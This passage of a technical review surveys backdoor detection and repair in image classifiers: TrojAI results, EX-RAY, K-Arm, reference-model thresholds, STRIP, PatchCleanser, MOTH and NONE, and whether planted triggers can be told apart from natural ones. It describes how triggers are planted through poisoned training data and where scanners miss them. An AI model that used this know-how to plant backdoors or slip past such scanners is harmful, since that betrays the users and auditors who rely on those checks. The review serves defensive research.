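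Many detectors still did much worse. One team's Round 3 detectors did well on Round 3 models but poorly on those from Rounds 2 and 4. Some Round 3 detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers team also worked on Round 2, but none worked well on Round 4. Some of that team's Round 4 detectors did well on Round 2 and reasonably well on Round 3, which Reese and colleagues count as progress towards more general detectors. The team had by then worked with models from all three rounds, which may also have helped.

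They checked for overfitting within Round 4 by comparing each detector's results on the published models with its results on two hidden sets. After a poor first attempt, the Purdue and Rutgers team submitted three detectors that did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next detector did worse on the published models but improved enough on the hidden ones to meet the programme's target. A developer with only the published models would have preferred one of the previous three.

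Reese and colleagues measured the decline by cross-entropy, which doesn't separate false positives from missed backdoors, so it is unclear how much came from clean models. But a threshold chosen on the published models would carry the same risk, because a detector that has memorised those models gives them unusually clear scores.

### When the training recipe is known

A small number of reference models can be enough if the user controls how they are trained. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a consumer protection authority checking a company that trains models for customers. The authority orders a model from the company, supplying the training images and knowing the training recipe. It then trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models itself, varying the random initialization and the order of the images, and checks whether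 the company's model behaves more like the clean models than the backdoored ones.

A model's score is its median distance from the clean reference models, where distance means how differently two models respond to the same pictures. Berta and colleagues left out one model at a time, set the threshold using the rest, and then classified it. With the best kinds of test pictures, they made two errors on the 28 ordinary CIFAR-10 models and none on the adversarially trained ones. They therefore recommend that the authority order adversarially trained models.

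In these experiments, an attacker adds a whole category of foreign images to one class, such as a type of object that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. This attack has no small pattern for a scanner to find, and K-Arm, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, did no better than guessing on the adversarially trained models. The results therefore don't show that 14 clean models are enough to calibrate a patch scanner. Berta and colleagues also avoided the hardest cases by excluding the foreign category that a clean model already assigned most readily to the attacked class, which they describe as the closest to a natural backdoor. Finally, a scanner that raises no false alarms on 14 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 23%.

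### One downloaded model and a few pictures

Someone who has downloaded a single model usually lacks the training images and often doesn't know how the model was trained. Xiang and colleagues point out that a user with accurate clean models for the same task could use one of those instead of inspecting the suspicious one. Their shadow models avoid this problem because they are too poorly trained to replace the suspicious model, but the poor training also means they may not resemble it.

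Clean reference models are quick to train for small pictures. On one graphics card, a CIFAR-10 model took 31 seconds, so 100 took less than an hour. For the larger pictures of TinyImageNet, each model took 41 minutes, or about 34 hours for 50. Pictures may be harder to find than computing time. Xiang and colleagues also tried training on 100 pictures per class, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4,300 for road signs, but they had to discard 40% of the reference scores to keep detection at a similar level. Some users have far fewer pictures, such as the teams in TrojAI's Round 4, who had 2 to 5.

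Some of these methods take too long to use on large models. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that MNTD needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models. It gives 48 hours as the time needed to make one backdoored image encoder, a network that turns pictures into embeddings. Making 2,048 of them one after another would take more than 11 years.

Mirzaei and colleagues use only one clean reference model. Their detector gives a model pictures that belong to none of the model's classes, alters them slightly to raise the model's confidence, and measures the average increase. They set the threshold by fitting a normal distribution to the increases for individual pictures on the reference model. They report 90.7% accuracy if the user has some clean pictures from the model's task, and 79.4% without them. But the spread between pictures on one model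 doesn't measure how much clean models differ, so the threshold doesn't correspond to a known false-positive rate. Under the conformal rule, one reference model can never give a p-value below 50%.

For a common task such as ImageNet, the user could download reference models instead of training them. The 20 ImageNet models that Tao and colleagues took from PyTorch's official site would be a natural choice. They share a task and classes, though their architectures differ, and the user has to trust that all of them are clean. With 20 reference models and a 5% level, the most extreme one sets the threshold, so a single backdoored reference model could cause the user to miss a backdoor in the inspected model.

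Scanning them would also take a long time. The search for the kangaroo pattern took four minutes for one pair of classes. If a search for a universal trigger took four minutes per class, each model would take 67 hours and all 20 about eight weeks.

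## Can a natural trigger be told apart from a planted one?

A better threshold on trigger size can't separate planted triggers from natural ones, so a scanner must also measure another property. Several tests do this. The best-documented ones remove most false alarms on TrojAI's models, though one also discards up to 30% of the correct detections. Each test assumes a particular difference between natural and planted triggers, and without such an assumption, nobody can tell the two apart in general.

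### Swapping neurons between two classes

EX-RAY, the filter that Liu and colleagues added to ABS, assumes that a natural trigger contains the features that normally distinguish the target class from the victim class, such as the symbol on the blue octagon. A planted trigger can be anything, such as a purple polygon, so it usually has little to do with those features.

EX-RAY compares neurons instead of pixels, because the same feature can appear in different places in different pictures. A "neuron" here is a feature map, the grid of responses that one filter gives across the picture. EX-RAY splits the classifier at an inner layer. The function $g$ computes that layer's values from a picture, and $h$ computes the answer from those values.

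EX-RAY starts by looking for the smallest set of neurons that separates the victim class $V$ from the target class $T$. For a victim picture $x_v$ and a target picture $x_t$, it looks for a mask $M$ with a number between 0 and 1 for every neuron, such that

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_v)+M\odot g(x_t)\big)=T\qquad\text{and}\qquad h\big(M\odot g(x_v)+(1-M)\odot g(x_t)\big)=V$$

In the left-hand condition, the victim picture takes the target picture's values at the neurons in the mask and keeps its own values everywhere else, and the classifier must output $T$. The right-hand condition is the same swap in the opposite direction. Swapping every neuron satisfies both conditions, so the search starts with all of them in the mask and makes the mask as small as it can while both conditions still hold. To get one mask for two whole classes, EX-RAY pairs their pictures at random, since trying every pair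 would take too long.

It then repeats the search on victim pictures with and without the recovered trigger. The pictures with the trigger already get the answer $T$, so this mask contains the neurons through which the trigger works. If $M_1$ is the mask for the two classes and $M_2$ the mask for the trigger, EX-RAY calls the trigger natural when

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})\ >\ \beta\cdot\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

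Suppose a layer has five neurons, with $M_1=(1,\,1,\,0.5,\,0,\,0)$ and $M_2=(1,\,0.8,\,0,\,0,\,0.2)$. The overlap is 1.8 and the smaller mask adds up to 2, so the overlap is 90% of the smaller mask. With $\beta=0.8$, the trigger counts as natural. If $M_2$ were $(0,\,0.2,\,0,\,1,\,0.8)$, the overlap would be only 10%, and EX-RAY would report an injected trigger.

The two masks can differ even for a natural trigger, because the pairing is random and the user may have only a few pictures. EX-RAY therefore also tries each mask in place of the other. If the swaps still produce the intended classifications for more than 80% of the pictures, it also classifies the trigger as natural. It classifies a model as clean if it finds all the recovered triggers to be natural.

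Both directions of the swap matter, because a trigger can work by hiding what identifies the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. In one clean model from TrojAI's third round, ABS recovered a trigger that resembled the target sign's central symbol. The two masks shared one neuron when Liu and colleagues required only the swap towards the target class, but many when they required both swaps.

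### Fewer false alarms, more missed backdoors

Liu and colleagues ran ABS with its generous size limits and then filtered the results with EX-RAY:

| Models and type of search | Clean models still flagged | False positives removed | Correct detections lost | Accuracy, ABS alone | Accuracy with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches | 19 of 552 | 91% | 22% | 71% | 88% |
| Round 2, filters | 32 of 552 | 89% | 22% | 63% | 87% |
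| Round 3, patches | 46 of 504 | 78% | 15% | 70% | 87% |
| Round 3, filters | 39 of 504 | 88% | 30% | 53% | 81% |
| Round 4, patches | 53 of 504 | 85% | 23% | 44% | 86% |
| Round 4, filters | 46 of 504 | 88% | 27% | 53% | 81% |
| ImageNet, patches | 0 of 17 | 100% | 0% | 71% | 100% |

The EX-RAY paper summarises this as 78–100% fewer false positives, 0–30% more false negatives and 17–41% higher accuracy. The false-negative figure is the share of correct detections that EX-RAY discarded. The number of missed backdoors rose much more steeply, from 22 to 78 of 276 for Round 2 patches.

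The accuracy gains, given in percentage points, depend on the mix of clean and backdoored models. The Round 4 patch comparison has 504 clean models and 143 backdoored ones, so calling every model clean would be 78% accurate, far better than ABS alone and only 8 points worse than ABS with EX-RAY.

The false-positive rate and the share of backdoors missed don't depend on what fraction of the tested models have backdoors. For Round 2 patches, adding EX-RAY to ABS cut the false-positive rate from 39% to 3%, but it also lowered the share of backdoors found from 92% to 72%. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about 83% of the models flagged with EX-RAY would still be clean, compared with 98% for ABS alone.

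EX-RAY also works with other scanners. It reduced the number of clean Round 2 models that Neural Cleanse flagged from 332 to 73, but correct detections also fell from 180 to 127. A competing team's finished detector flagged 17 of 158 clean models on its own. Adding EX-RAY reduced this to 9, with one fewer correct detection.

The EX-RAY filter also makes it practical to search for large planted triggers. When Liu and colleagues let ABS use up to 600 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, it flagged all 20 clean models they tested. EX-RAY cleared 16 of those and left all five models with a planted composite trigger flagged, but these samples are small.

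EX-RAY can misclassify a natural trigger as planted. In one clean model, the victim and target signs were so similar that an arbitrary-looking pattern was enough to make the model confuse them. Because the pattern resembled nothing that distinguishes the signs, EX-RAY classified it as planted. EX-RAY can also misclassify a planted trigger as natural if the trigger consists of target-class features.

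Other natural triggers, such as the watermark on ImageNet's cartons, could cause the same false alarm as that arbitrary-looking pattern. If a user gave EX-RAY validation pictures, the cartons in them would have no watermarks, so the neurons that respond to the watermark might not appear in the mask for the two classes. EX-RAY could then report the watermark as injected, although nobody planted it to attack the model.

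### Why distance and attribution did worse

A simpler test would measure the distance between the network's activations for victim-class pictures with the trigger and its activations for target-class pictures. If a natural trigger adds target-class features, this distance should be small. Liu and colleagues computed the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) for two models from Round 2. It was 0.59 for a planted trigger and 0.74 for the natural trigger in the clean octagon model, the opposite of the expected order. The distance counts every neuron, including those that don't affect the choice between the two classes.

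Attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributes to the classifier's output. Liu and colleagues used one to keep only the 10% most important neurons, but the resulting distances, 0.22 and 0.21, were no better. A neuron can help the classifier recognise a sign without helping to distinguish it from a similar one, as with a neuron that responds to the blue shape both octagons share.

For Round 2 patches, filtering by L2 distance left 93 clean models flagged and lost 66 correct detections, while EX-RAY left 19 clean models flagged and lost 56 correct detections. DeepLIFT, an attribution method, left only 11 clean models flagged but lost 102 correct detections. Overall, EX-RAY judged 30 more of the 828 models correctly than the best attribution method.

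EX-RAY's lead is much smaller in other tests. For Round 2 filters, it got only four more models right than DeepLIFT. For Round 3 filters, it got three more right than a version of itself that swaps in only one direction. On the ImageNet models, neither EX-RAY nor plain L2 distance made any mistakes. The results support comparing what separates two classes, but they don't show that EX-RAY's full procedure is always necessary.

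### Searching in the opposite direction

Small natural triggers between similar classes tend to come in pairs, one in each direction. A planted backdoor works in one direction only, so the reverse trigger should be much larger. K-Arm, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, uses this difference to tell them apart.

K-Arm divides its search into short rounds and spends each on the class or pair of classes that looks most promising. The score for a pair depends on how fast its trigger has been shrinking and how small it is now. To check for symmetry, K-Arm also optimises the reverse trigger and divides the pair's score by the reverse pair's score. Late in the search, when size dominates the score, this ratio is roughly

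$$A(V,T)\ \approx\ \frac{\text{size of the trigger from } T \text{ to } V}{\text{size of the trigger from } V \text{ to } T}$$

Triggers of 100 and 110 pixels have a size ratio of 1.1, which suggests two similar classes. Triggers of 100 and 900 pixels have a ratio of 9, which suggests a backdoor.

On clean models and models with polygon triggers, the symmetry check raised K-Arm's accuracy from 75% to 89% in Round 2, from 79% to 91% in Round 3, and from 80% to 89% in Round 4, but roughly doubled the scanning time. These figures don't separate false positives from missed backdoors. In the competition, K-Arm's cross-entropy was 0.35 in Round 2, 0.29 in Round 3, and 0.33 in Round 4, while ABS combined with EX-RAY scored 0.32 in all three rounds. The two tests seem about equally useful on these models, where similar traffic signs are a common source of natural triggers.

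The symmetry assumption is less convincing for other models. A universal perturbation pushed GoogLeNet's predictions toward a few dominant labels. If patches behave similarly, it is easier to push images into some classes than out of them, and a natural trigger can be as one-directional as a planted one. A planted trigger between two similar classes could also look symmetric.

Shen and colleagues apply the check only to label-specific triggers because they think natural features are rarely mistaken for universal backdoors. But Tao and colleagues found universal natural patches in every image model they searched, and the check does not cover those patches.

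### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) compare the suspicious model with a copy from which they have tried to remove any backdoor. They make the copy by training the model further on a small set of trusted pictures. This training pushes the copy's internal representations away from the original's while keeping its weights close to the original's and preserving its accuracy on trusted pictures. It is meant to erase functions that the model doesn't need for the trusted pictures.

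For each class $c$, they then search for a trigger $p$ that affects the original but not the copy:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(c,\ f(x\oplus p)\big)+\ell\big(y,\ f_{\text{rep}}(x\oplus p)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x\oplus p$ is the picture with the trigger applied, $y$ is its correct label, $f$ is the original model and $f_{\text{rep}}$ is the repaired copy. The first term is small when the original model classifies the picture as $c$, and the second is small when the repaired copy still gives the correct label.

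The test relies on repair removing planted triggers and leaving natural ones. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect the original model and its repaired copy to share many universal adversarial perturbations because the two are so similar. If they are right, a natural trigger will usually fool the copy as well, and the search will reject it. On CIFAR-10, for example, Neural Cleanse recovered an airplane-like pattern that no attacker had planted. A repaired copy that still recognises airplanes should respond to that pattern too.

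If the repair fails, the copy keeps the planted trigger, and the test may miss the backdoor. If the repair also weakens a natural trigger, that trigger works better on the original than on the copy, and a clean model can look backdoored. The test also needs trusted data. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired models with 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, or 500 images, and 2.5% of ImageNet's, or about 31,000, which is more than TrojAI's teams had in Round 4.

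The published score for this test seems to contain a mistake. For each class, it takes the trigger's success rate on the original and subtracts the share of pictures that the copy still classifies correctly. A trigger that fools only the original would score close to zero, even though the search is meant to find such triggers. Lukas and Kerschbaum presumably meant to subtract the trigger's success rate on the copy.

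### Smoothing the classifier before the search

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, modify the classifier before searching for a trigger. They average its answers over 40 copies of a picture, each with random noise added. In one version, a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) first cleans up the copies. The averaged classifier is less sensitive to faint pixel patterns, so a search on it tends to produce visible features instead of what looks like noise.

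SmoothInv starts from a single clean image. It looks for a change of limited strength that makes the smoothed classifier predict a given class, then adds the same change to other images. Because the strength is fixed in advance, the size of the change can't identify the target class, so SmoothInv identifies it by the attack success rate (ASR) on the other images. For backdoored ImageNet classifiers, the recovered triggers had an ASR close to 100%. Changes computed for normal classes barely transferred to other images.

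This resembles the expected transferability that Xiang and colleagues proposed for two-class models, and it has the same difficulty with natural triggers that transfer. SmoothInv assumes that a search on one picture will find a planted trigger but not a universal natural one. This is plausible, since the search doesn't reward a pattern for working on other pictures, and Park and colleagues found that perturbations made for one picture look quite different from universal ones. But a class for which SmoothInv finds nothing may still have a natural trigger that a search on many pictures would recover.

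Smoothing also can't remove every natural trigger. It should suppress responses to noise-like patterns, but a classifier that recognises a junco by its beak should still recognise it under moderate noise. Sun and Kolter compared the target class with normal classes in backdoored models, so their result is evidence about harmless classes flagged alongside the target, and only indirectly about clean models.

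### Restricting where the search can look

Two other approaches restrict the search itself. BTI-DBF (2024) first identifies the internal features that a model needs to classify clean images, then looks for a trigger that works through the remaining ones. It assumes that a planted trigger uses its own features. But clean models have leftover features too, and in its published form BTI-DBF flagged every clean model that Yang and colleagues tested. *BAN* (2024) argues instead that this approach depends too heavily on backdoor features being easy to distinguish from benign ones, a weakness that would mainly cause missed backdoors.

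*DISTIL* (2025) generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model guided by the classifier under inspection. This avoids many of the meaningless pixel patterns that an unrestricted search can return. The method assumes that the diffusion model can easily generate the planted trigger. The model can probably also easily generate natural triggers that look like real objects or textures, such as a bird's beak, so the restriction should help less against these than against natural triggers that look like noise.

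### The same data with two histories

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that some such assumption is unavoidable. It considers a defender who has the training images and wants to find the ones an attacker manipulated. Many defences treat these images as outliers, but recognising an outlier requires knowing what normal data look like, and nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed. The attacker can also choose any pattern as the trigger.

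To support the argument, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing any labels, and the hats became a trigger that pushed predictions for other pictures towards "cat". In another example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball". An attacker could use either object in the same way, although only the hats involved tampering with the dataset.

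Suppose two people deliver identical training sets in which many cats wear hats, but one person photographed the cats that way and the other edited the hats in. A detector that examines only the images must classify both sets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Examining the trained model doesn't help either, because identical training sets can produce the same range of models.

This argument is informal, and it is strongest when the attacker's pictures could plausibly have come from an honest source, which is not true of a mislabelled picture with a yellow square added. But even a defence that catches yellow squares relies on an assumption about triggers or labels. Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind existing defences, such as Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small.

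They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of models on pictures with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training pictures have that feature. A higher output means that the model favours the picture's given label more strongly. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

which measures how much one more example helps. An effective trigger must be strong at some point, since the model doesn't respond to it without poisoned examples and responds reliably with all of them. If another feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

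They estimated these strengths by training 100,000 models per attack on random subsets of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. The assumption held in seven of eight settings, and in the eighth once they used smaller subsets. After they removed the highest-scoring tenth of the images (a fifth in one setting) and retrained, the triggers had almost no effect, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

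This is useful for cleaning a training set, but it doesn't show whether somebody tampered with the set. The procedure always removes a fixed share of the pictures, so it would remove legitimate pictures from an untampered set, probably those with a strong natural feature. The assumption makes detection possible again by treating the strongest natural feature and the planted trigger as the same kind of problem.

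### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, replace the examples with a theorem. Clean training examples come from a probability distribution $P_0$ and manipulated ones from another, $P_b$. If the attacker manipulates a share $\gamma$ of the data, the training examples come from the mixture

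$$P_1=\gamma P_b+(1-\gamma)P_0$$

The $N$ training examples are drawn from either $P_0$ or $P_1$, with equal probability. The detector uses the trained model and some additional clean examples to classify which distribution the training data came from. Its risk is the probability of a wrong answer, so guessing gives a risk of ½. Pichler and colleagues ask for a detector whose risk stays below a limit $\alpha$ for every attack in a permitted set, without information about which attack was used.

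To make the task easier, they give the detector all the training data and exact knowledge of $P_0$. They also require $P_b$ to be very different from $P_0$. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and require it to be at least $1-\beta$. With $\beta=0.001$, the distributions barely overlap. Even so, if the number of possible examples $|\mathcal X|$ is infinite, no detector can guarantee a risk below ½. If it is finite, a risk of at most $\alpha$ requires

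$$N\,(N+L)\ \ge\ L\,(\beta\,|\mathcal X|-1)\qquad\text{where}\qquad L=\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, this comes to at least $10^{3697}$ training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is a few dozen.

A simple case helps explain numbers this large. Suppose every possible picture is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws only from a secret random selection of one picture in a thousand. The attacker's distribution is then very different from the clean one, but every picture in it could also be clean. A detector that doesn't use the secret selection can identify the attacker only if pictures repeat more often than they would in clean data. With $256^{3072}$ possible pictures, collecting enough samples to find those repeats would take practically forever.

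In that case, the attacker's pictures contain no patch and no wrong labels, and they needn't create a working backdoor. The theorem requires a detector to handle every pair of sufficiently different distributions, which includes far stranger changes than a small pattern that sends pictures to one class. It rules out only a detector that works against everything, so a good patch scanner could still exist. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific settings, and they recommend basing detectors on explicit assumptions about the data or the attack.

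### What clean data and reference models restore

More clean data alone doesn't get around the theorem. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the bound, because the result holds even for a detector that is given the exact clean distribution but lacks information about the attack.

Pichler and colleagues identify conditions that make detection possible. One is that the number of possible examples is small, which is not true of images. Another is that clean and manipulated examples never overlap, so someone who knows the clean distribution can detect the attack from a single example that could not have come from it. The most useful is that the permitted attacks are restricted enough for a program to learn, from clean examples alone, to recognise data from a different source. With enough clean examples, a detector can then do almost as well as one given both the clean distribution and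 the attack.

This last guarantee applies to a detector that has the suspicious training data. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has only the model and a few images, so the guarantee doesn't cover them even if the restriction on attacks is realistic.

Once the user has recovered a trigger, he no longer has to consider every possible attack, only whether training without tampering produces a response to that pattern. If he has a clean data set for the task, he can train reference models on it and check whether the pattern has the same effect on them. If it does, tampering isn't needed to explain the response. In the tennis ball example, any model trained on unaltered ImageNet would serve as a reference.

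If the pattern doesn't transfer, it may be a planted trigger, but it may also exploit a defect in one network or a harmless peculiarity of its training pictures. In the example of the two identical training sets, a comparison with reference models trained on cats without hats would flag both deliveries because the hats are unusual relative to the reference data, but it couldn't determine who put them there.

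## Do backdoor defences remove or block natural triggers?

Lukas and Kerschbaum compare a model with a repaired copy of itself, which works only if repair removes planted triggers and leaves natural ones in place. Repair methods that look for traces of an attack seem to leave natural triggers mostly intact. Retraining a model on triggers recovered from it weakens both planted and natural triggers, and natural patches can lose most of their effect. It is less clear whether such retraining stops scanners from flagging clean models.

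### Checking each picture as it arrives

STRIP inspects incoming pictures instead of the model. It overlays a picture with many clean ones in turn, gives each blend to the classifier, and computes the entropy of the output:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Entropy is near 0 when one class has nearly all the probability, and 1 when two classes split it equally. An ordinary picture is hard to recognise when blended with another, so its blends usually have high entropy. A strong planted trigger still produces the target class in most blends, so STRIP rejects pictures with unusually low entropy.

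Tao and colleagues (2024) tested STRIP on 20 clean ImageNet models, with the cut-off set to reject 1% of clean pictures. They used 1,000 clean pictures and the same pictures with a natural trigger added. STRIP let through fewer than 20% of the pictures with universal patches on only 4 models, and fewer than 20% of those with label-specific patches on only one. It protected none of the models against style triggers.

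Their explanation is that a natural trigger consists of features the model learned from ordinary pictures, so in a blend it gets mixed up with similar features from the other picture. This is plausible, but they didn't run STRIP on planted triggers in comparable ImageNet models. The 20% mark is also strict. Universal patches on these models mostly had an ASR somewhat above 80%, so up to a fifth of the triggered pictures may have kept their correct label, and STRIP wouldn't be expected to reject those.

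Activation Clustering splits all the pictures that received one label into two groups by their values in the model's last hidden layer. A clear split suggests that one group got the label through a trigger. In the same study, sets that included natural-trigger pictures looked no more suspicious than clean sets. Many clean sets had high scores, so a stricter cut-off would not have helped.

### Masking the trigger

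PatchCleanser is meant to guarantee the right answer even when a picture contains a trigger. It moves a black mask across the picture and classifies every masked version. If all the versions get the same answer, it accepts that answer. Otherwise it adds a second mask to the first and tries all positions again. Suppose a sticker makes the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. When the first mask covers the sticker, the answer returns to "stop", and a second mask elsewhere shouldn't change that.

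The guarantee holds only if the classifier still recognises the clean picture under any two masks, each big enough to hide the trigger. Tao and colleagues could certify 0.20% of pictures against natural patches, and none against patches that vary from picture to picture, faint changes to the whole picture, or style changes. They explain that a mask large enough to cover a widespread trigger also hides the object.

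That explains the zeros, but the result for patches is more surprising, since some natural patches cover less than 1% of the picture. This is possibly because the search for these patches limits the number of changed pixels without forcing them to lie close together, so the mask may have to be much larger than the pixel count suggests. A mask hides a planted sticker just as well as a natural one of the same size and shape, so PatchCleanser's failure can't be used to tell whether a trigger was planted or natural.

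### Removing neurons that clean pictures don't use

Fine-pruning runs clean pictures through a model, removes the neurons that respond least, and briefly retrains the rest on clean pictures. This works against a planted backdoor that relies on neurons clean pictures don't activate. A natural trigger such as the junco's eye and beak presumably relies on neurons that also help recognise real juncos. Those neurons are active on clean pictures, so fine-pruning would keep them.

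Tao and colleagues pruned clean CIFAR-10 models, keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%, and then searched the pruned models for triggers. Patches worked as well as on the original models, and style triggers were only slightly less effective. Tao and colleagues report similar results for two other repair methods, ANP and NAD, but give no figures. *DECK* (2022) warns that methods for removing planted backdoors may be hard to adapt to normally trained models, which may lack the damage those methods are designed to find.

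This is weaker support for Lukas and Kerschbaum's assumption than it seems. A repair of a backdoored model usually counts as a success if the attacker's trigger stops working, even if the model has other triggers. The test on clean models was harder because any new trigger counted as a failure, and a repaired backdoored model would probably fail it too. Diagnosis depends on whether a particular natural trigger found before the repair still works afterwards, and a fresh search for triggers doesn't establish that.

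In the same study, Tao and colleagues also applied Sun and colleagues' smoothing method to a clean ImageNet model, and the resulting triggers had an ASR of only about 2%. They present this as a failure to find natural backdoors, but it is the right outcome for a scanner meant to find planted triggers and ignore natural ones, if it holds for more than one model.

### Teaching the model to ignore recovered triggers

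Unlearning trains the model further on pictures of the victim class that have a recovered trigger pasted on but keep their correct labels. Liu and colleagues tested this in *EX-RAY* on five clean CIFAR-10 models and five with planted label-specific backdoors, allowing the same repair budget for each. They measured how large a trigger had to be to work on the repaired model. For planted triggers, the average size rose from 19 to 97, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.4%. For natural triggers, the average size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell further, from 88.7% to 85.9%.

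Liu and colleagues expected this difference. They see a planted backdoor as behaviour that lies outside the normal data and that ordinary examples can correct, whereas they see a natural trigger as coming from the data itself.

They also give the trigger sizes for every pair of classes in one model of each kind. In the backdoored model, the attacker's trigger made automobiles be classified as airplanes (classes 1 and 0 in the standard numbering), and unlearning raised its size from 21 to 106. Triggers from all the other classes to airplane had also been small, between 21 and 40, probably because the planted behaviour had spread. Most of these grew to between 92 and 119, but the ship-to-airplane trigger grew only from 21 to 50, making it the smallest in the model. It was also unusually small in the clean model, at 29, so the similarity between ships and airplanes is probably natural. After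 such a repair, a scanner would find this natural trigger instead of the planted one.

*Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents MOTH, a method that extends unlearning to all pairs of classes. For each pair it chooses, MOTH finds the smallest trigger in each direction and trains the model to ignore both at once. It then moves to the pair that seems to have the most room for improvement. Turtles and birds, for example, can be pushed further apart than cats and dogs, which soon reach their limit.

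In normally trained models, MOTH increased trigger sizes by an average of 120%, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, natural triggers grew by 133%, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it may be possible to weaken natural triggers with less loss of accuracy than in that experiment. MOTH also reduced the ASR of planted triggers from almost 100% to 1% on average.

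Does this protect a model against other kinds of natural trigger? To find out, Tao and colleagues replaced MOTH's trigger search with their own and hardened a CIFAR-10 model in two ways, once with patches and once with feature-space triggers, the kind that includes filters and style changes:

| | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature-space triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
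| ASR, patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| ASR, dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| ASR, input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| ASR, composite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| ASR, DFST (style) | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Hardening with patches cut the success rate of two related kinds of trigger to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing, but it did much less against style changes. As expected, it did not affect composite triggers, which may replace half the picture. The reductions are for a single model, and the same search supplied both the training and test triggers, so a different search might find patches that the model never learned to ignore.

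Ordinary adversarial training protects less well against patches. In the five adversarially trained ImageNet models discussed earlier, only the strongest training pushed natural patches over the size limit, and it greatly reduced accuracy. Stronger training also didn't reliably weaken natural feature-space triggers. Their ASR was 20% in a model trained against changes of up to 1.0 (L2 distance), but 60% in one trained against changes of up to 3.0.

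### Preventing triggers during training

Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence* (2022), intervene earlier, while the model is still learning. Their method, NONE, is based on a geometric argument. A fixed patch sets certain pixels to fixed values, so every picture carrying it lies in the set

$$\{x:\ m\odot x=m\odot p\}$$

where $m$ marks the patch's pixels with ones and $p$ holds its colours. This set is a flat slice through the space of possible pictures. If the trigger always works, the classifier assigns the whole slice to the target class.

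Wang and colleagues argue that networks form such flat regions when too many neurons behave linearly. A common type of neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If its input is positive for nearly every picture, the neuron is effectively a linear function.

NONE looks for such neurons after each round of training. It divides a suspicious neuron's values into a lower and an upper group, treats the lower group as normal, and discards training pictures whose values in the upper group are too far from the lower group's average. It then resets the suspicious neurons and continues training. If the training data is clean, any pictures it discards are unpoisoned.

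The geometry describes planted triggers better than natural ones, because the theorem assumes that the trigger always works and that the model has no other trigger. Consistent with this, NONE reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 93% to 2% for planted triggers, but only from 71% to 41% for natural triggers, across four models and patches covering 2% to 12% of the image.

Wang and colleagues also compared NONE with older defences. Each cell below gives the ASR for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, NiN first and VGG16 second:

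| Defence | Planted, one target class | Planted, a different target for each class | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 88% / 72% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% / 100% | 57% / 83% | 88% / 67% |
| ABL | 100% / 100% | 78% / 87% | 86% / 72% |
| NAD | 53% / 99% | 14% / 40% | 88% / 73% |
| NONE | 2% / 5% | 1% / 1% | 34% / 31% |

The paper concludes that existing methods can't handle natural triggers. But Activation Clustering, used here to filter the training data, and ABL, which suppresses whatever the model learns suspiciously fast, did little against many of the planted triggers in these networks either. ABL did reduce a planted trigger's attack success rate to under 2% on ResNet18, but this comparison of natural triggers did not include that network. The clearest contrast came from NAD, which repairs a trained model using clean images. It weakened planted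 triggers in three of the four cases but left natural ones as strong as before.

It is uncertain how much NONE reduces accuracy. In the test on natural triggers, VGG16's accuracy fell from 90.78% to 81.83%. In a separate test on clean data, the same network lost only about one percentage point on the same dataset. The settings presumably differed, and it is unclear whether those with the smaller loss weaken natural triggers at all. The paper also gives two different attack success rates for natural triggers on this network with NONE, 31.49% and 37.49%.

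### Does hardening prevent false alarms?

Making natural triggers in clean models larger should make a small planted one easier to recognise. Tao and colleagues report that MOTH reduced a state-of-the-art scanner's false positives by 81.25%. This equals 13 out of 16, so the test may have involved as few as 16 false positives.

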